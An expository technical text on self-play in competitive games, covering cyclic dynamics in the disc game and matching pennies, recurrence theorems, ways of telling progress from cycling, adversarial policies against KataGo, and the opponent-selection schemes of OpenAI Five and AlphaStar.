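To see what self-play does in a purely cyclic game, Balduzzi and colleagues use one in which each agent has just two parameters and is a point in a disc. Let the radius be 2. The score is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the center and the sine of the angle counterclockwise from $v$ to $w$. So $v$ beats any agent that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, and wins by the most at a quarter turn. It ties with agents in its own direction or directly opposite. An agent at the center ties with every agent, which makes it the game's Nash equilibrium. Three agents spaced evenly around the center play rock-paper-scissors. The game is cyclic because $w_1$ and $w_2$ both average zero over the disc.

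The slope in $v$ is $(w_2,-w_1)$. With a copy as the opponent, it becomes

$$F(x) = (x_2, -x_1)$$

which is at right angles to the line from the center and points clockwise. With a step size of 0.1, self-play takes the agent from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+0.1x_2,\; x_2-0.1x_1)$. The new version's score against the old one is $0.1(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, so every update produces a winner unless the agent is at the center. Starting from $(1,0)$, the agent turns clockwise by about 5.7 degrees per step:

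| Step | Position | Score against previous version | Score against first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, -0.10) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (-0.03, -1.08) | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 31 | (-1.17, -0.06) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 32 | (-1.17, 0.06) | 0.14 | -0.06 |
| 48 | (0.09, 1.27) | 0.16 | -1.27 |
| 63 | (1.37, 0.01) | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| 64 | (1.37, -0.13) | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Training looks successful for the first 16 steps. After that, the current version's lead over the first version shrinks, and from step 32 to step 63 the current version loses to the first, even though each version beats its immediate predecessor. If disc-game scores are treated as log odds, as Bertrand and colleagues do, the agent at step 48 wins 54% of its games against the version from step 47 and 22% against the first version.

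A developer who compared each version only with the last would never notice the loop. The 63 winning margins of the first lap add up to about 8.7, but at the end of that lap the agent scores slightly below zero against the first version. In a transitive game the two numbers would be equal. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues call the difference a curl and show that in the disc game it is twice the area that the path encloses. Step-by-step gains therefore mislead most when the path is a long loop through very different strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues address the problem by training populations of agents and measuring how the population performs.

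The disc game looks artificial, but Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove that practically any symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games, each with its own pair of coordinates, when the agents are described suitably. The sum may need infinitely many terms, and the coordinates may be complicated functions of the original parameters.

Even so, a disc game doesn't have to produce cycles. Bertrand and colleagues show that this depends on where the available agents lie. If the center of the disc game is inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the agents, a single loop of wins runs through them all, and if the center is outside, there are no cycles. (They set aside the borderline case.) For example, if the only possible agents are those with $x_1=1$, the score is $w_2-v_2$, which is a transitive game with the rating $-v_2$. Self-play among these agents would lower $x_2$ as far as possible.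 The same score formula therefore has a fixed target for some sets of agents and not for others.

### Testing for a fixed function

Is there some other function $g$, perhaps a less obvious one, that self-play climbs in the full disc game? If self-play were gradient ascent on $g$, then $x_2$ would be the derivative of $g$ with respect to $x_1$, and $-x_1$ its derivative with respect to $x_2$. For any smooth function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so we would need

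$$\frac{\partial (x_2)}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\partial (-x_1)}{\partial x_1}$$

The left side is 1 and the right side is -1, so no such $g$ exists. The same test works for any game with a smooth $\phi$. A game can fail it only if changing the opponent changes the learner's slope, which never happens in a transitive game.

Failing this test doesn't rule out a fixed objective, because a process can keep increasing a function without following its gradient. If each update in the disc game also pulled the agent toward the center, the field would be $(x_2-x_1,\,-x_1-x_2)$. This field fails the test for the same reason, but the agent now spirals inward, so closeness to the center is a fixed objective that increases throughout training.

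The worked example also has such a function for the first 139 steps. The agent's distance from the center depends only on the agent, and every update increases it by about 0.5% because each step follows a straight line instead of the curve. But a greater distance doesn't make the agent stronger in any useful sense. Its average score over the disc stays at zero, while its exploitability, the most that any opponent can win against it, roughly doubles from 2 to nearly 4.

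Soon afterwards the agent reaches the edge. If the program puts it back on the edge whenever an update takes it outside, the agent circles there for as long as training continues, taking about 63 steps per lap. No continuous function of its position can now rise at every step, because the path is recurrent. Over many laps, the agent comes arbitrarily close to places it has been before. A continuous function would have to take nearly its old value there, which it can't do if every step since has raised it.

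The outward drift is a side effect of the step size. One lap takes the agent 37% farther out with steps of 0.1, but only about 3% with steps of 0.01. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues find that as the steps shrink toward zero, self-play follows an exact circle, so it is recurrent from the start. They also warn that this solution applies only if training adjusts the disc coordinates directly. If the agent is a network whose coordinates depend on its weights in a complicated way, the path will be distorted and may not close.

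A game can also have cycles without any recurrence in training. Let each agent be a single number, with the score

$$\phi(v,w) = (v-w) - (v-w)^3$$

The slope at $v=w$ is always 1, so self-play raises the number forever, and the number is a fixed target. But an agent beats rivals that are less than 1 behind it and loses to those farther back. For instance, an agent at 0.6 beats one at 0, and one at 1.2 beats the one at 0.6, but the one at 0 beats the one at 1.2. The agent in training eventually loses to most of its own past versions, so steady progress on a fixed target doesn't guarantee that an agent gets stronger.

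In one sense, some fixed function always exists. Charles Conley proved that a system has a continuous function that strictly falls along every path outside its "chain recurrent" points. Reversing the function's sign gives one that rises. A point is chain recurrent if one can follow the system's motion from it and get back with occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) applies this theorem to games. *α-Rank* (2019) concludes that every game is a "potential" game, one with a function that guides the players toward a solution, if chain recurrent sets count as solutions in place of equilibria. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), the theorem means that such systems always converge to something arbitrarily close to a cycle.

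This claim is much weaker than saying that self-play optimizes something, because the function may be constant over all the agents of interest. In the disc game with very small steps, self-play moves an agent around a circle back to where it started, and tiny nudges can move it from any circle to any other. Conley's function therefore has the same value for every agent in the disc. In a transitive game whose rating has a single peak and no other flat spots, the function keeps increasing as self-play approaches the best agent.

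## Strategy cycles: where they occur and how they are detected

The circling in the disc game isn't peculiar to that game. Self-play also goes round in circles in matching pennies, one of the simplest competitive games there is. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. Let the matcher show heads with probability $\tfrac12+a$ and the opponent with probability $\tfrac12+b$. The matcher's average score is then $4ab$ and the opponent's is $-4ab$. If both follow the slope of their own score,

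$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -4a$$

So the matcher moves toward heads when the opponent favors heads, and the opponent moves toward tails when the matcher favors heads. The quantity $a^2+b^2$ changes at the rate $2a(4b)+2b(-4a)=0$, so the two players circle the equilibrium (both at one half) at a constant distance. As before, if they move in separate steps instead of continuously, the circle becomes an outward spiral.

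In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) found that training against the latest opponent produced orbits around the equilibrium in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, and a lopsided version of matching pennies where one player should show heads 3/5 of the time and the other 2/5. When they trained four pairs of agents side by side and matched each agent with whichever opponent in the group currently did best against it, the agents came close to the equilibrium. So the circling depends on the choice of opponents as well as on the game.

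### Recurrence in zero-sum games

Cycling also doesn't depend much on the learning rule. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned against the opponent's actual play. The player then picks the probabilities that give the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which is meant to prevent staking everything on the action that is ahead. A penalty based on entropy gives exactly the replicator equation, with a player's probabilities in place of a population's shares. A penalty based on the squares of the probabilities gives the circles above, with a speed that differs only by a constant factor.

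Their main theorem is about two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all of their actions. In these games, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof tracks the differences between the running totals of what a player's actions earn. An action's earnings depend on the opponent's probabilities and not on the player's own, so a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves. The differences also stay within a bounded region, because a quantity calculated from the running totals and the equilibrium never changes. (For the replicator equation, this quantity amounts to the Kullback-Leibler divergence that stayed constant in the rock-paper-scissors population.) Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that such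 a motion must almost always return close to where it started, because a cloud that never overlapped any of its earlier positions would eventually sweep out more volume than the region contains.

Recurrence is a weaker property than a closed loop. In a game with many actions, play may take a very long time to return near its starting point, and it need not follow the same path afterwards.

If we add to rock-paper-scissors a fourth option that loses to the other three, the equilibrium doesn't use it. Learners gradually abandon it and then cycle among rock, paper and scissors as before. In general, Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that play drifts toward the actions that some equilibrium uses and keeps moving among them. Play can settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it, a condition they call "a fairly restrictive requirement".

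The theorem shows that self-play is not guaranteed to settle down even if each side learns sensibly. None of this proves that a large neural network must cycle, however. The theorem assumes continuous time and a separate probability for each action, whereas a network uses the same parameters in many situations and learns in finite steps from a sample of games.

### The path and its average

Although play keeps cycling, its average over time converges. In the rock-paper-scissors population, rock's growth rate is $s-p$, the share of scissors minus the share of paper. After one full cycle, rock is back at its starting share, so its growth rate must have averaged zero, and scissors and paper must have had the same average share. The same argument for paper shows that rock and scissors had the same average share. All three therefore average one third, even if the population was never close to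 equal shares.

The general result uses regret, the amount by which a player's average payoff falls short of what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that their learners' regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, the two players' regrets add up to the combined exploitability of their average strategies. For matching pennies with the entropy penalty, the constant is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for each player, so after 100 units of time the combined exploitability of the averages is at most 0.014. But the players' current strategies at that time may be just as exploitable as their initial ones.

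Two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same training run if one tested the average strategy and the other tested the latest agent. Low regret wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since converging, cycling and even chaotic learning can all have low regret. The average can also be hard to use, because averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't produce a network with their average behavior. In practice, one would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each game.

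The average is also the more fragile of the two results. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, looked at games whose payoffs change in a regular rhythm while the equilibrium stays put, as when two firms compete in a market with seasons. Play is still recurrent, but its average may not approach the equilibrium. A variant of matching pennies shows how this can happen. Let the two players swap roles at regular intervals, so that the matcher becomes the one who wants the coins to differ. The equilibrium remains at one half for both, but every swap reverses the direction of the circle. If the swaps come too soon for a full lap, the players go back and forth along the same arc forever, and their average lies to one side of the center. (The average payoffs behave better. In two-player games of this kind, Fiez and colleagues prove that they do converge,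 to the average of the equilibrium payoffs.)

In nature, payoffs may change because of what the players do. For example, a species that becomes common can use up the resource that made it successful. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) mentions negative frequency-dependent selection as one reason to study such cases. It shows that a large class of these systems is equivalent to a bigger game with fixed payoffs, in which the environment is one more player. When this bigger game is zero-sum, or becomes so after rescaling the payoffs, and has an equilibrium that uses every option, the whole system is recurrent, so the cycling persists even though the environment responds to the population. The average behavior still converges to the equilibrium of the time-averaged game.

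### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles in games people actually play are most common at middling levels of skill. If height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow toward both ends. Poor players can improve in ways that help against almost anyone. Reasonably good players have a variety of styles, each with weaknesses, and near-perfect players have few weaknesses left to exploit.

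To test this on a given game, Czarnecki and colleagues collected many strategies of different strengths, played them against one another and put the results in a payoff table. They then sorted the strategies into layers by a method they call Nash clustering, which computes an equilibrium of the table, removes every strategy it uses to form the top layer, and repeats this with the remaining strategies until none are left. A strategy that beats all the others forms a layer by itself, while rock, paper and scissors all end up in the same layer. The number of strategies in each layer roughly measures the width of the spinning top at that height. The team reported the expected shape in nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Go on very small boards, and StarCraft II.

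The StarCraft II results came from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program whose training left behind a large population of saved policies. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, used a different method to examine a table of results among 888 of these policies. They drew two policies at random for each side and examined the resulting two-by-two game. In some of these games, each side has a choice that is better whatever the other side does. In others, only one side has such a choice. In a third kind, neither side does and the best responses form a cycle, as in matching pennies. Games where both sides have a clearly better choice are the most common, but the matching-pennies kind makes up a significant share.

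To compare stages of training, Marris and colleagues gave both sides the same fixed policy as one option and drew the alternative at random. When the fixed policy came from early in training, both sides usually did better by switching to the alternative, and when it came from late in training, both usually did better by keeping it. With a policy from the middle, results varied more and cycles were more common. They conclude that the results broadly support the spinning-top hypothesis.

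The support is weaker than it sounds. A policy that loses to or beats nearly everything in the table can hardly be part of a cycle with random members of that table, so some narrowing at both ends is bound to appear. The narrowing also doesn't show whether the late policies cycle among themselves.

The other problem, familiar from the decomposition theorem, is that a small game can count as cyclic when no loop of wins exists. Suppose B beats A in 60% of games, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 55%. The order from strongest to weakest is B, A, C. Suppose also that one side can choose only between A and B, and the other only between A and C. If both start with A, the first side prefers to switch to B. Against B, the second side prefers C, which loses to B less often than A does. Against C, the first side prefers A, and against A, the second side prefers A, so both sides are playing A again.

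### A loop at superhuman strength

Even if cycles become rarer as players get stronger, a program much stronger than any human can still be part of one. An example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, like AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it is so weak in general that it loses to human amateurs. The three form a cycle in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

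The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. (Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack, which refers to the shape of the ring and not to cycles among strategies.) The attack also works on other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

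This cycle is consistent with the spinning-top hypothesis only because the tip of the top is perfect play, and KataGo is evidently well below that. The case also shows how much the layers depend on which players are in the payoff table. In a table of human players and one version of KataGo, KataGo would be alone in the top layer. With the adversary added, the table contains a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, all with win rates close to 100%. The equilibrium then gives each of the three roughly a third of the weight, so Nash clustering would put them in the same layer.

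Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defenses against this weakness in KataGo. The first was extra training on hand-made positions of the kind the attack produces. The second repeatedly trained a new adversary and then retrained KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Some of these defenses worked against known attacks, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won more than three quarters of their games, mostly with new versions of the ring attack.

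This failure differs from the one in the disc game, where the agent became weak against opponents it used to beat. A defended KataGo could still stop the old attack but lose to a similar new one. Tests against old opponents would detect the disc-game agent's forgetting but not KataGo's weakness to the new attack.

### Evolving programs with a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured cycling and general strength in the same experiment. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code. Some warriors scatter crash-causing instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

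The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the system kept an archive of the best warrior for each type of behavior, defined by how many parallel threads a warrior started and how much of the memory it used. The system repeatedly picked a warrior from the archive, asked the model for a modified version, and tested that version in simulated battles. The new warrior entered the archive if it was the first of its type or scored higher than the archived warrior of that type. The round's champion became an opponent in later rounds.

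A warrior scored by surviving and by outliving the others, so its score always depended on its opponents. A battle between two warriors was worth two points, spread evenly over the length of the battle and split equally at each moment among the warriors still alive. If one crashed halfway through, the survivor got 1.5 points and the loser got 0.5.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written programs. For 96.3% of the programs, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But each warrior did so against only 27.9% of them on average, so optimizing against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

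They then ran the full process from 96 different starting programs and varied the number of past champions each new one faced. To look for cycles, they counted trios of champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one cut the number of such trios by 77%. This result was not entirely guaranteed, because each new champion trained in battles with all its opponents at once, while the count used battles between two programs.

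A separate measure of general strength was the share of 317 human-written programs that a champion could beat or draw with, without having trained against them. This share rose over the rounds at every history length, including the shortest, where cycles were most common. Champions could therefore cycle among themselves and still improve against outsiders, so finding a cycle among an agent's past versions doesn't show that training achieved nothing.

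The champions of different runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human-written programs, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in different animals. It suggests that some strategies work well against almost any opponent, and that changing opponents can push a lineage toward them. But the effect is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. According to the trend the researchers fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

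### Telling progress from cycling

Score alone rarely distinguishes progress from cycling. When two evenly matched sides train against each other, each wins about half its games, whether both are improving, cycling or getting worse. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) points out that one side's score can rise because it got better or because the other side got worse. The agent with the best score may therefore only have had the worst opponent. To compare several training methods, Anne and colleagues enter the agents from all of them in one tournament, so that no method gets credit for beating its own weak opponents.

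An Elo rating has its own blind spot. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Suppose a developer saves four versions of an agent, and each wins 64% of its games against the one before. The full results might look like either column here:

| Match | Steady progress | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | 64% | 64% |
| Version 3 against version 2 | 64% | 64% |
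| Version 4 against version 3 | 64% | 64% |
| Version 3 against version 1 | 76% | 50% |
| Version 4 against version 2 | 76% | 50% |
| Version 4 against version 1 | 85% | 36% |

The first three rows are the same in both columns. Ratings based on those matches alone put version 4 ahead of version 1 by 300 points, though in the right-hand column version 4 usually loses to version 1. Zhong and colleagues avoid this mistake by holding a tournament among all the saved agents and fitting the ratings to all the results at once. In the cyclic case, this gives all four versions the same rating, because each wins half of its games. Equal ratings fairly summarize the versions' average strength, but they wrongly imply that all six matches are even, when only two are.

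Win rates against past versions reveal cycles that ratings do not. Under steady progress, the newest version wins more often the older its opponent is, whereas in a cycle it loses to versions from far enough back, as it did in the disc game. This test only requires keeping the old versions and playing some extra games. A full payoff table requires more games, because 888 policies make nearly 394,000 pairs, but it also lets one count the loops, compute the equilibrium and see which old policies the equilibrium still includes.

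All of these methods compare agents only with one another, so none of them can show whether the whole group is getting better. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied this problem with games simple enough to make any improvement obvious. In one game, each player is a pair of numbers, and bigger numbers are better, but a match compares two players only in the position where their numbers are closest. Suppose evolution starts with (2, 4). The player (4, 5) beats it, because 5 is more than 4. Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5), because 6 is more than 5. But (2, 4) beats (1, 6), because the closest numbers are now 2 and 1. Each new player has beaten the one before it, while the sum of the two numbers has gone from 6 to 9 to 7 and back to 6.

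Watson and Pollack also showed that coevolution can fail without any cycle. When two populations play a game in which the larger number wins, one can get so far ahead that all its members beat every member of the other. All members of the same population then have the same score, so selection cannot favor larger numbers, and random mutations can undo the earlier gains.

Researchers can't measure an agent's true quality directly in Go or StarCraft II, so they use substitutes. One is to test the agent against a fixed set of opponents kept out of training, like the human-written programs in Core War. Because these opponents stay the same, results from different rounds can be compared, but an agent may do well against them and still have a weakness that none of them exploits. The other is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. If the new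 opponent wins, the agent is at least as exploitable as that result shows. If it doesn't, the agent may be sound, or the search may have been too short or have started in the wrong place.

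## Training against past versions and leagues: OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Developers can train an agent, as well as test it, against its past versions and opponents trained to beat it. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, learned partly by playing its own past versions. AlphaStar did the same in StarCraft II, and it also faced agents that trained only to find weaknesses. Both projects adapted a much older method for solving games, fictitious play.

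### Fictitious play

George Brown described fictitious play in 1951. Each player assumes the opponent will pick at random from the opponent's past choices, and plays a best response to that mixture. In the self-play version, a single learner repeatedly finds a best response to an equal mixture of all its past policies and adds this response to the mixture.

Suppose a learner starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors. Its best response is paper, which it plays for three rounds, until the history contains enough paper for scissors to do better. If two choices are equally good, it keeps the current one. It then plays scissors for six rounds, rock for nine and paper for twelve.

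| Rounds so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 0.13 |
| 109 | 28 | 36 | 45 | 0.08 |

The learner's latest choice never settles, but the mixture of its choices so far does, because each run of the same choice makes up a smaller share of the history than the run before.

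A learner that played the best response to only its own latest choice would also play rock, paper and scissors equally often. It would still do so if a win with rock counted double, although the equilibrium of that game is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium proportions in both games.

The reason lies in what happens when a successful reply joins the mixture. Take a two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same finite set of options, and let $V$ be the average score of the best response against the current mixture. Once this response makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mixture, its score against the mixture is

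$$(1-\varepsilon)V + \varepsilon\cdot 0$$

because every policy scores zero on average against a copy of itself. So the reply wins less as it becomes more common in the history. Some other policy may benefit from the change and eventually do better. The learner then switches to that policy, whose advantage shrinks in the same way. When the history is long, each addition changes the mixture only slightly, so no policy can get far ahead before the learner switches to it. In the limit nobody can win anything against the mixture, which makes it a Nash equilibrium strategy.

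In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give this convergence as the reason training against all past versions avoids cycles. But only the mixture converges, so the theorem doesn't cover the recent agents that OpenAI and DeepMind chose to play against people. Neither project computed exact best responses, either. They drew past versions at random for training games, and the network improved as much as it could from those games.

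### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a network with about 159 million parameters between June 2018 and April 2019. Five copies of the network played as a team, each controlling one hero. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

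The newest version of OpenAI Five played against itself in 80% of training games and against past versions in the other 20%. OpenAI added the past versions to prevent what it called "strategy collapse". An agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can win with a narrow set of strategies, and may forget how to counter others.

Some past versions appeared more often than others. Every ten iterations, the system added the current agent to a pool of past opponents. Version $i$ in the pool had a quality score $q_i$, and the system chose it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. A new entry received the highest score already in the pool. If the current agent lost to a past version, the scores stayed the same. If it won, the system lowered that version's score:

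$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of versions in the pool and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that some versions play more games. In any one game against the pool, version $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and loses with some probability $w_i$, so on average its score falls by

$$p_i w_i\cdot\frac{\eta}{Np_i} = \frac{\eta w_i}{N}$$

How fast a version's score falls depends only on how reliably the current agent beats it. Suppose the agent beats one version in 90% of games and another in 50%, and both start with the same score. After an average of 250 pool games per version, the harder opponent is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the easier one. If the agent later forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to fall, so the agent gradually plays against it more often again.

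Berner and colleagues also used the scores as a rough sign of progress. While the agent was improving quickly, past versions soon became useless as opponents and their scores dropped. When progress slowed, the agent faced a much wider range of past versions.

### Rewards relative to the other team

OpenAI said its goal was to maximize the chance of beating professional players. Training used a more detailed reward, because it is hard to tell from a single result after 45 minutes which of thousands of actions helped. Each hero gained 5 points for a win and 6 points for every 1,000 gold it collected, and lost 1 point when it died. Heroes were also rewarded for experience, health and damage to enemy buildings. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of game time, because heroes become so powerful late in a game that the late rewards would otherwise far outweigh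 the early ones.

The system then subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides collects 1,000 gold, the gold adds nothing to any hero's reward. If the enemies collect 2,000 each, a hero with 1,000 gets -6 points instead of +6. Without the subtraction, two copies of the agent could both have earned high rewards by leaving each other alone and gathering gold.

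The subtraction also makes the rewards relative. The gold a hero collects depends partly on the hero alone, but the difference between that gold and the enemy's also depends on the enemy. After the subtraction, the two teams' rewards add up to zero in every game, however good the agent becomes. The detailed rewards therefore gave the agent more frequent feedback but didn't measure its absolute skill.

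The shaped rewards may also have pulled the agent away from winning. Berner and colleagues modeled them loosely on a type of reward shaping with theoretical guarantees, but they say the guarantees don't apply to their version. The policy that earns the most points may therefore not be the one that wins most often. In a small experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more data.

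### How well OpenAI Five held up

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it in a total of 42 games, so at least 13 of the defeats came from teams that had beaten it before. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, often because they were already losing. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

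This makes it unlikely that OpenAI Five had a weakness that ordinary teams would find by chance. It is weaker evidence against hidden weaknesses, because the average team played little more than two games, far fewer than the adversary that exposed KataGo's weakness had to practice.

OpenAI tracked training progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, by playing each new version against a fixed set of 83 reference agents, most of them from OpenAI Five's own history. The system avoided reference agents rated more than 10 points away from the version it was testing, since lopsided games give little information. So the ratings would probably not have shown if a new version had begun to lose to a much older one.

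A second training run showed that OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions, was far from perfect play. OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the software, whereas OpenAI Five had trained through more than twenty changes to its network and environment. After two months, Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Since Rerun used nearly the same method, it was probably a better player overall and not a specialist like KataGo's adversary. OpenAI Five was still highly exploitable in the technical sense, because a policy existed that beat it almost every time.

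### AlphaStar's league

Past versions of an agent use only strategies it has already tried. AlphaStar's designers wanted opponents that would look for new ones. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player plays one of three "races", Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Choosing an army resembles rock-paper-scissors, since many armies are strong against some others and weak against the rest.

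DeepMind first trained a network for each race to imitate human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks ranked above 84% of human players. Twelve learning agents, four for each race, started from these networks and trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days.

From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of an agent and added it to the league as a "player". Almost 900 players accumulated in this way. The twelve agents had three different roles:

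| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% past players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or frozen copies of them if the current ones are too strong | Past players of every kind |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
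| Return to the imitation network | Never | Every time a copy joins | 25% of the times a copy joins |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind eventually tested against humans. Their games against one another are ordinary self-play, which makes them learn fast. "Forgotten opponents" are earlier versions of the main agents that the current agent can no longer beat. If there are none, and no past exploiter is hard for it to beat, the agent uses that 15% of its games for more self-play.

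A main exploiter only needs to beat the current main agents, not play StarCraft well in general. It might do so with a surprise attack they can't stop. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against all three, a frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents keep playing this copy until they learn to defend against it. The exploiter then restarts from the imitation network and looks for a different attack. If it kept its parameters, it might continue to refine the same one. A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents plays older, weaker copies of them half the time, because an agent that always loses has little to learn from.

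League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter can use a risky strategy without facing an opponent that specializes in beating it.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Equal sampling of past players, as in fictitious play, would waste most of an agent's games on opponents it beats nearly every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with what they call prioritized fictitious self-play. If learning agent $A$ beats player $B$ with probability $x_B$, then $B$ is its next opponent with probability

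$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate players and $f$ is a weighting function. The usual choice is $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, which favors the hardest opponents, more strongly the larger $p$ is. An alternative is $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favors opponents of about the agent's own strength. The table shows an agent with three possible opponents, and takes $p=2$:

| Agent's win rate against this opponent | Equal sampling | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
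|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

For example, the opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a squared weight of $0.1^2=0.01$. The three weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and dividing each by their sum of 0.90 gives the percentages. With $x(1-x)$, the hardest opponent appears less than half as often as it does with squared weights. Main exploiters use this second rule when they practice on older copies, and so do struggling main agents, since games against a far stronger opponent can be as useless as games against a far weaker one.

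The squared weights differ most from equal sampling when a single player has found a weakness in the agent. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 players, but 10% against one exploiter. With equal sampling, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, so losing to it barely lowers the agent's average win rate. With the squared weights, it appears in 77% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe their rule as a smooth approximation to raising the agent's worst result in the league, whereas fictitious play raises its average result.

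This also counteracts cycling directly. An agent that goes around a loop, like the one in the disc game, eventually starts losing to its old versions, and prioritized sampling would then match it against those versions more often.

As a result, the training objective becomes harder to define. Even if the league stopped growing, the mixture of opponents would still shift with the agent's own win rates. An agent's worst result against a fixed set of players depends only on the agent, but AlphaStar's set kept growing, and a new player can only lower that result or leave it unchanged.

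### Parts of the objective that come from humans

AlphaStar's training pushed agents to stay close to human play as well as to beat the league. Throughout, agents incurred a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network. The main agents also received rewards for following human strategies. The system picked a human game at random and recorded its build order (the first 20 units and buildings, in sequence) and everything the player built later. The closer the agent came to this record, the larger its reward. Each of these rewards was active only 25% of the time, so that the agent could also develop its own strategies.

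The imitation network and the recorded games stay the same throughout training, whoever the opponents are. Opponents affect these terms only by influencing which situations come up and whether the agent survives long enough to finish its build order.

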